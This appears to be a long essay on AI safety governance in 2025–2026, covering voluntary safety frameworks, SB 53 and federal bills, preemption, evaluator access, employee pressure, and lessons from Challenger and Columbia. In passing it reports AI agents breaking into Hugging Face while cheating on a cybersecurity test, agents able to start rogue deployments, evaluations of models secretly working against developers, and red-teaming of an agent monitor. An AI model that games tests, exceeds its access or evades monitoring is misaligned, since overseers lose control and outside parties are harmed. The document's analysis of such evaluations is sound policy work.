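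Developers published safety frameworks before any law required them. A framework is essentially a list of "if-then" promises. The company names a danger, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and chooses a threshold, the level of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. It then tests each new model. If the model reaches the threshold, or the tests can't rule that out, the company has to add the safeguards before going ahead. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons.

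In the 2023 first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would pause training until they were. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version is built around roadmaps for the company's safety work and published reports on the risks its models pose.

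Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one company may not make the world safer. If the careful developers stop, the less careful ones set the pace, and those that stopped can no longer do safety research on the newest models. This argument is serious because a rival's dangerous model is just as dangerous if Anthropic stops developing its own.

Critics saw a much larger loss. The newsletter Transformer called its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The main objection is that the old promise mattered most in a close race, when a company has the strongest reasons to continue, and the new policy lets the company continue in that situation. The company also has to judge its own lead, and if it wants to continue, it can easily decide that its rivals are close behind. The best defence of version 3.0 is that Anthropic might have broken the old promise under enough pressure,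 in which case outsiders are better off knowing. But that possibility is also a reason not to rely on voluntary promises.

SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when the new version took effect. The law makes a developer's framework enforceable but lets the developer change it. After a material change, the developer only has to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days, and no official has to accept the justification. So the state can fine a developer for breaking a promise but can't stop it from withdrawing the promise first. A British oil operator could not drop a major safeguard from its safety case so easily.

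Companies' promises to a government can be just as weak. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. That may deter companies that want government contracts, but it depends on what this president cares about.

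### The federal bills

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It came from a 269-page draft that they released in June and later split into 11 bills to suit the House's committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the bill's three tiers of developers. Every frontier developer would have to report on new models and serious incidents. Large ones would also have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. Developers in the top tier, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would have to retain an independent verification organisation to assess their safety continuously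 and give it access to unredacted records at any time.

This would fix several weaknesses of SB 53. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so companies could no longer weaken theirs below that level. Losing control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody got hurt. Most fines would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million.

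The bill's safety standard is less demanding than it looks. The verifier has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, whereas British offshore law requires operators to keep the risk to workers as low as is reasonably practicable. Under the American test, a very useful model could pass even if its developer could cheaply make it safer. The verifier would also have to compare benefits such as faster medical research with a small chance of mass death, and engineers have no agreed way to do that.

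The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model if the Secretary found that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. The fine for disobeying would be up to $10 million per violation per day.

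The Senate produced its own proposals in September, including a negotiators' draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two senators tried a faster route, unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once unless someone objects. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Republican, asked for a vote on a bill to require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology first and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions (News, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*).

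On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, the Democrat Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI safety board. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*). Warner said he would keep trying. One senator can block a bill this way, so we can't infer from either defeat how the full Senate would have voted. Republican leaders were probably the greater obstacle, because the Speaker of the House had warned against smothering innovation and Trump had dismissed the need for urgent rules.

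### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico revealed that Anthropic had been privately showing members of Congress a bill of its own. It resembled the FRONTIER Act in many ways. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents, and registered outside evaluators would review them regularly. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

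The important difference was how the government could stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could order a model stopped, and the company could challenge the order afterwards. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other federal agency could suspend a model. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's.

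Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued that these conditions would make dangerous work extremely hard to stop. He said the government would have to show how and when the model could cause a catastrophe and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would give no weight to the regulator's expertise, and an order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin thought it unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction the following year would count as "present or impending", the draft's phrase for an imminent risk.

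Wiblin also found a clause that listed the power to halt a model because of an imminent catastrophe as one that states would lose. The leaked text didn't connect this clause to the part that overrides state law, so as written, states would have kept the power. He suspected a drafting error and feared that the finished bill would remove the power.

In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi accused Anthropic of putting its business interests and political risk ahead of safety. But he also quoted Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it did more than other leading developers had done. Bullock thought the draft had better rules than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information but was weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write detailed rules.

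Bullock pointed out that those are the powers a hostile president could most easily abuse. Anthropic had reason to worry. According to CNA, the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill reflected proposals the company had published earlier in the year and would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". According to Wiblin, Anthropic's head of federal affairs then published a long defence, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better but blamed poor communication. Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state law. As Wiblin understood it, states would be able to set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but still couldn't halt a model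 themselves.

If an official can act before a judge agrees, a president may use that power to punish a company, but waiting for a judge may leave a dangerous model running while lawyers argue. The choice between the two bills depends partly on which would be worse. Distrust of the president is a reason to involve a judge, but it doesn't justify keeping the states out. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court, which seems a better design because it keeps the judge's protection against political abuse without depending on one cabinet member to start the case.

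### Whether federal law should override state law

Since at least 2025, the administration and parts of the technology industry have sought *preemption* for AI, meaning that federal law would override state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

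Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported the response of Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group. He said a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. But political pressure can work even where legal authority is doubtful. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's senate to oppose a bill much like SB 53, calling it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a committee of Utah's lower house without dissent, but then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House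 Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Industry mainly argues that a company can't sensibly follow fifty sets of state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and 131 became law. It also estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

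The argument about conflicting rules is much stronger for AI law in general than for the laws in this section, because only three states have major laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and those laws overlap heavily. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, says conflicting rules burden smaller businesses most. But SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It also lets California accept federal incident reporting in place of its own system if the federal rules are at least as strict.

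State politicians of both parties have resisted the suspension of state AI laws. The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act included a three-year suspension of state laws on how developers build AI models, and on 16 June 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove that provision. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

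The FRONTIER Act as introduced is narrower. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk, but these are the areas that SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 cover. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress not to override state laws until the federal replacements are ready. Overriding them sooner could leave a gap, because the Commerce Department would need at least several months to write its rules and a court challenge could delay them further.

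The balance shifted in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep laws that protect people more. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus that plans to help write bills.

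A federal minimum would protect the state laws, but courts would have to decide which laws are "more protective". If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while a state gave them 15 days but covered many more kinds of incident, a judge could reasonably find either law more protective. Industry would also still face much of the patchwork of state laws it complains about, which may be why Schruers says his real aim is a "harmonized national approach".

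By the end of November Trahan had not released the full text of the new version. In September Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, but on 2 December Keith still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The new Congress takes over in January 2027, the same month New York's law takes effect.

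## Pressure from the public, staff and powerful people

Much of the pressure on AI companies to be careful comes from people such as customers, employees, voters and rival executives. They can't fine a company, but their disapproval can cost it money.

The condition for obeying a rule, C < p × F + L, includes bad publicity in L, the firm's other losses from disobeying. The invented firm in the section on safety rules saved $50,000 a year by breaking the rule. Suppose the local newspaper reports every firm the inspectors catch, and a report costs the firm more than $1 million in lost orders and departing workers. At a 5% chance of detection, this adds more than $50,000 a year to the expected cost of breaking the rule, so obeying becomes cheaper without any new law.

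### How disapproval reaches a company

Customers can put pressure on a careless company by leaving it, but only if they can tell that it is careless. Few people who use a chatbot can judge how well its developer tests for dangerous abilities. A company can also endanger people who aren't its customers, and they can't protect themselves by taking their business elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

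Employees probably have more influence. Wiblin argues that public criticism of AI companies has achieved a lot for the modest effort behind it, because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing and because the companies fear that staff will decide they work for "the bad guys". A company with that reputation would struggle to keep and hire the people who build its models.

Investors can withhold money, and insurers can refuse cover. Both care mainly about losses they would bear themselves, so they may ignore a small chance of a disaster whose damage would far exceed the company's worth. A company may improve its conduct to prevent a stricter law, though this motive weakens once politicians lose interest. Executives care about their standing with other executives, especially when an accident at one company would hurt all their companies.

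### What one press release achieved

The best measurement of publicity's effect on safety comes from Matthew Johnson, an economist who also worked on the random-inspection study. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications about workplaces with large penalties. The cutoff for a press release was $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. OSHA was far more likely to publicise violations with penalties just above the cutoff than just below it.

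Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff much as Li and Singleton used theirs to study inspections. He used OSHA inspection records to check whether other employers in the same area and industry as the penalised workplace improved more when the penalty was just above the cutoff than just below it.

After an OSHA press release about one company, other companies within about 5 kilometres had 73% fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). A typical inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%, so the nearby companies improved about one and a half times as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. The effect weakened with distance but extended to 50 kilometres. The average improvement across that larger area was 75% of what inspecting every workplace would have achieved, according to Johnson's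 slides, also titled *Regulation by Shaming* (2022).

A press release reaches many employers at once, so these effects add up. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. Injuries also fell, which makes it less likely that employers had just become better at hiding violations.

OSHA had to inspect a workplace and find serious violations before it had anything to publicise, so the figure of 210 doesn't mean that a regulator could replace inspections with publicity. Some employers may have improved because the news reminded them that OSHA issues large fines, in which case they were responding partly to the law.

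Johnson thinks the main reason was fear of how workers would respond. The American Economic Association reports that workplaces improved only where unions were strong. Johnson's slides make the more cautious claim that the effect was "much larger" in areas with more union members. Publicity gave workers an argument, but they needed bargaining power to use it. The effect was also larger in areas with strong local newspapers.

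AI researchers have bargaining power even without a union if their employer can't easily replace them. OSHA publicised violations that its own inspectors had documented, but outsiders rarely have such solid information about AI companies.

### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which reviews its members' plants. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission had long believed it should regulate plants rather than people, so it was reluctant to interfere with how companies managed their plants.

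The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) rated the plants and showed the ratings to chief executives in front of their peers. An executive could ignore a critical letter more easily than a low rating that everyone in the room had seen. The other executives cared because another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public and the government against every reactor in the country. The title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a detailed account of how the industry changed after the Three Mile Island accident, refers to this shared risk.

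Suppose ten companies each run one reactor, and each reactor has a 1% chance a year of an accident that would make the government close all ten. (These numbers are invented.) The yearly chance of closure is about 9.6%. A company that makes its own reactor perfectly safe lowers this only to about 8.6%, but if it helps persuade all ten companies to halve their risk, the chance falls to about 4.9%. Each company therefore has a selfish reason to put pressure on the others.

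INPO still works in roughly this way. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Jeff Place of INPO explains that its reviewers look for gaps in a plant's performance, record each serious one and its causes as an "area for improvement", and work with the plant to close it. INPO also sends other plants reports on accidents and smaller events, with recommendations, so that they can learn from one company's mistake.

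Embarrassment may not have been enough on its own. A reader commenting on a blog by Devanney claims that in its early days INPO got a couple of chief executives fired by threatening to withdraw its certification, which their companies needed to keep their insurance. The reader gives no names, and the comment is weak evidence. If the claim is right, INPO's members were also responding to the risk of losing their business.

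Rees regards the institute as a surprising success for self-regulation. The evidence shows cause and effect less clearly than Johnson's because there was no similar group of American reactors without INPO. The government regulator also became more intrusive after the accident, so peer pressure worked alongside a real legal threat.

AI developers have only a limited stake in each other's safety. The electricity companies that ran nuclear plants mostly served separate areas and gained little from a neighbour's trouble, whereas an AI developer may gain customers when a rival has an embarrassing accident. A disaster bad enough to make governments halt the whole industry would hurt every developer. To prevent one, they would need to act on that shared interest beforehand, whereas the nuclear companies founded INPO only after an accident.

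### Resignations and a petition

Scripps News reported that two safety researchers resigned publicly from leading AI companies within about a week in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans to explore advertising in ChatGPT. She wrote in the New York Times that users had told the chatbot about their medical fears and troubled relationships, and that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to influence them in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to make sure an organisation's principles really guided what it did.

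There is no public sign that either company changed course because of them. OpenAI didn't respond to Scripps News, and later that month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training when a model's safeguards weren't ready.

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September may have had more effect. NDTV reported that he warned that AI could kill all humans and quit before his shares vested. His warning is more credible because he had a financial reason to stay. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) says the essay followed departures by researchers who had voiced such concerns. But the essay also came two months after the Hugging Face attack, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of Coxon's resignation.

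Employees also acted together by signing the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to pace AI development and had more than 1,100 signers at launch. In a later post quoted by Zvi, Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signers and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers, which implies a total of about 14,000 to 17,000 staff. Tom's Guide repeats a film's estimate that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most tasks. That estimate would put the signers below 7%.

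Even at the lower share, many people asked the government to slow down their own industry, which makes it harder for executives to dismiss the idea as something only outsiders want. But most employees hadn't signed, and by early December the government hadn't done what the signers asked.

### Amodei's essay and the outside evaluators

Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each AI company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to only the first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to match that commitment.

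Anthropic still launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a summary of its pre-release tests the same day. Anthropic had presumably done most of the work before the essay appeared, so the launch doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere. But his call for a slower pace was so far only a statement, whereas outsiders could check whether the companies had given evaluators access.

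Anthropic has started to keep its promise. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors use. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and certain details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may publicly explain the nature of a redaction and say whether it was justified.

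Anthropic's other arrangements give evaluators less independence. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results. The consulting firm Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

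OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators published some of the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the other terms.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Limits |
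|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed; a second project still awaits agreement |
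| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for bad behaviour | Six weeks; no public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

These terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Zvi also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

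OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also lets evaluators ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but Altman had promised more. His promise was still useful because "employee-like access" was specific enough for critics to compare with what OpenAI delivered.

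Outside evaluators also had access to these companies before the essay. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which METR says involved more direct access to non-public information than earlier outside evaluations. The autumn's public pressure therefore extended an existing practice.

The companies have given outsiders inside access, but it is too early to know whether this will change any decision about a model. METR's other work suggests that outsiders can find problems the companies miss. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, but this helps only if OpenAI fixes them.

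### Voters

More than half of voters in the November 2026 midterm elections said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to an NBC exit poll reported by Lau and colleagues. The question combined two issues that call for different policies. A voter may worry that AI will end humanity, or that a nearby data centre will be noisy and raise electricity bills. Companies had noticed the concern about data centres long before the election. In February, Anthropic promised to cover costs tied to its data centres as power bills rose, Scripps News reported.

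The Democrats who will lead congressional committees from January have promised to investigate AI companies. They and outside groups have said the investigations should cover how companies disclose safety incidents. Democrats also gained six governorships and five state attorney general offices, and attorneys general enforce several of the state AI laws. Voters have therefore increased the threat of new laws and stricter enforcement, but most of the effect on companies is still to come.

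Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has already reacted to the prospect of questions from Congress. Before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in December, the company announced new checks on where some of its chips end up. The checks concern exports to China, so we can't infer from them whether hearings would make AI developers more careful with their models.

### Pressure to move faster

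People can also use the same routes to push a company towards danger. Investors who have paid for rapid growth lose money when a company delays a model, and CNBC describes historic levels of capital flowing into AI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has tested that claim yet.

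National rivalry makes it politically harder to call for slower AI development. The argument is that if American companies slow down alone, Chinese companies will catch up, and the world's safety will depend on how cautious those companies are. Even the new AI safety caucus in the US House wants to curb the dangers "without sacrificing American leadership".

This argument has some merit, but it doesn't follow that every company must move as fast as it can. If the United States has a lead, it can use some of that time for safety work, and limits on chip exports could lengthen the lead. The Trump administration weakened its own case for speed in December 2025, when it agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Many members of Congress from both parties now want stricter export controls.

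Political leaders can also apply pressure directly. CNBC reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and doesn't want to impede the industry's growth. But the White House accord he promoted asked companies to use an outside auditor or evaluator, and OpenAI says its programme supports that commitment.

Trump can influence a company much faster than the public can. Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November during a scandal over his personal relationships, and on 17 November the board said it didn't intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then lobbied the directors, who had reinstated Huang by 23 November. The dispute wasn't about AI safety, but Trump needed only days to get the board of a very large company to reverse its decision, while OpenAI took two months to deliver a reduced version of the access Altman had promised.

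### Scandals and good publicity

People get angry about things they can see, which may have little to do with the biggest risks. METR concluded from its assessment in February and March that AI agents inside the leading companies plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without the company's permission. The public pledges of embedded evaluators came only after agents broke into Hugging Face in July. CNBC reported in October that the evaluators had worked in a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry until about two months earlier.

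A scandal can still be useful if people use the attention to build something that lasts. The Three Mile Island accident led nuclear operators to create an institute that still reviews plants 47 years later. The Hugging Face attack was also a fairly good warning, because it involved the loss of control that safety researchers worry about. Public attention helps less with a danger that isn't preceded by smaller incidents, such as a model that hides its behaviour until it can do serious damage. Evaluators and regulators have to look for that kind of danger without public pressure.

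Public pressure can also reward companies for looking safe. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found that reassuring statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match how their companies behaved commercially or what they said about new laws. Companies can also use outside evaluations as advertising. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an evaluation team and choose which staff the team may interview.

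Even a fully independent evaluator may give more reassurance than the tests justify. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure results are informative about how a model behaves outside the test. A company could therefore honestly publish a good result and still have a dangerous model.

Johnson's study suggests a partial remedy. OSHA decided what to publish, and the employer could not veto it. Evaluators should have the same right, and should be able to say what a company refused to show them. METR can comment on Anthropic's redactions, and Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something its employees said. With these rights in place, companies gain less from hiding bad news, because the public will at least learn that something is missing.

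Publicity can also hurt honest companies, because one that searches hard for dangerous behaviour and reports it may look worse than one that never checks. Embarrassing only the companies that report incidents would lead others to stop looking, so all companies should have the same reporting duties. Employees can expose some of what a company leaves out of its reports, though OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have made other employees more reluctant to speak.

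## How delivery pressure erodes safety margins

An accident or scandal can put a company under public pressure for a few months, but its staff face deadlines and budgets every working day. Most of the decisions they make to meet those deadlines and budgets do no harm, such as when a mechanic leaves a check for the next shift or a manager approves a launch with one question still open. Together, though, many such decisions reduce safety margins, and the people who make them rarely see the combined effect.

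### Rasmussen's model of drift

The best-known account of this process is Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). Rasmussen pictures an organisation's work as a point that can move around inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation goes broke; beyond the second, the staff have more work than they can accept; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe and an accident may follow.

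Managers want more output for less money, which moves the point away from economic failure. Workers look for ways to save effort, which moves it away from an unacceptable workload. Suppose a ferry company wants its ships to leave port sooner but doesn't hire anyone. The crew can't work harder indefinitely, so they find steps they can skip or do after departure. The ships now leave on time and the workload is bearable, but the point has moved closer to the third boundary.

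Safety margins can erode without anyone choosing to take more risk. People constantly try small changes in how they do their jobs, and they tend to keep the ones that save money or effort. Rasmussen compares this everyday variation to Brownian motion, the random movement of molecules in a gas.

An accountant can see financial failure coming, and exhausted workers can feel when their workload is too high, but the boundary of safe operation is much harder to see. Safety engineers normally back up one defence with another, so a worker who skips a check usually sees no effect. How much a worker can safely skip also depends on what people in other departments have already skipped.

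A company can become much less safe and still go a year without an accident. In an invented example, three departments each run one safeguard, and an accident happens only if all three fail at once. If each safeguard fails independently one time in a hundred, an accident happens once in a million operations. Now each department cuts corners until its safeguard fails one time in ten. Each safeguard is ten times more likely to fail, but an accident is a thousand times more likely, happening once in a thousand operations. At a hundred operations a year, the company would still have about a 90% chance of getting through any given year without an accident.

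One of Rasmussen's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. He traces the disaster to decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, berths, crew working patterns and sailing times. The people who made these decisions worked in different places and were trying to save money or time locally. He argues that if someone had prevented the final mistake, a different one would very likely have set off an accident later.

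Rasmussen's model also helps explain why investigators so often blame the operator. He points out that workers practically never follow written rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can go on strike just by following every rule. After an accident, an investigator can therefore almost always find somebody who broke one.

The model's main weakness is that it is a drawing without units, so a manager can't use it to measure how close the third boundary is or how fast the work is moving towards it. To judge whether delivery pressure has this effect, we need records of how standards changed before an accident, or statistics on many similar decisions.

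### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

NASA left unusually full records of one such change. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated at a televised hearing how the rubber failed in the cold. But Kroll, Smart and colleagues point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that some people at NASA and its contractors already knew about the danger.

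In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan investigated why NASA launched Challenger and introduced the idea of the normalisation of deviance. Under the original design, hot gas should never have reached the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. After the shuttle programme's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. They judged the damage acceptable because the ring had still sealed the joint and there was a second ring behind it. When later flights came back with damaged rings, the engineers compared the damage with what they had already accepted. Over several years, the working standard moved from no damage to damage similar to what they had seen before.

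On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. NASA's managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules as they understood them, and had not knowingly risked seven lives to keep to the schedule, as the popular account claims. But she also found that years of pressure over schedules and budgets had shaped what they considered an acceptable risk.

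If Vaughan is right, punishing rule-breakers would not have prevented the accident, because the standard had changed. The managers still bear some blame, because some of the engineers felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally a contractor had to show that it was safe. Delivery pressure probably had its clearest effect on this burden of proof, since a team behind schedule demands more evidence for stopping than for continuing.

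### What a clean record proves

Challenger was flying the shuttle's 25th mission, and all 24 earlier crews had come home. This record was much weaker evidence of safety than it looked. Even if each flight had an independent 4% chance of losing the shuttle, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 0.96²⁴, or about 38%.

| Chance of losing the shuttle on each flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
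|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 4% | 38% |
| 10% | 8% |

NASA's flight record is evidence against a 10% chance of disaster per flight, but it does little to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a loss to rule out a 1% chance with the usual 95% confidence.

Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Someone who thought both figures equally likely before the first flight should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance of being right after 24 safe flights. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, a rate of about 1.5%.

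NASA had better evidence than its count of safe landings, because some boosters came back with damaged seals. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found heat damage on all four flights with a joint temperature of 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer flights. The forecast for Challenger's launch was much colder than any of these. The discussion on the evening before the launch concentrated on the flights with damage, which showed no clear link with temperature unless they were compared with the undamaged flights.

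A near miss can provide information that a success doesn't, but delivery pressure gives people a reason to treat the near miss as proof that the backup works.

### Columbia and Scorpion

NASA lost a second shuttle 17 years later. During Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. On 1 February the damaged shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it mainly as a maintenance problem.

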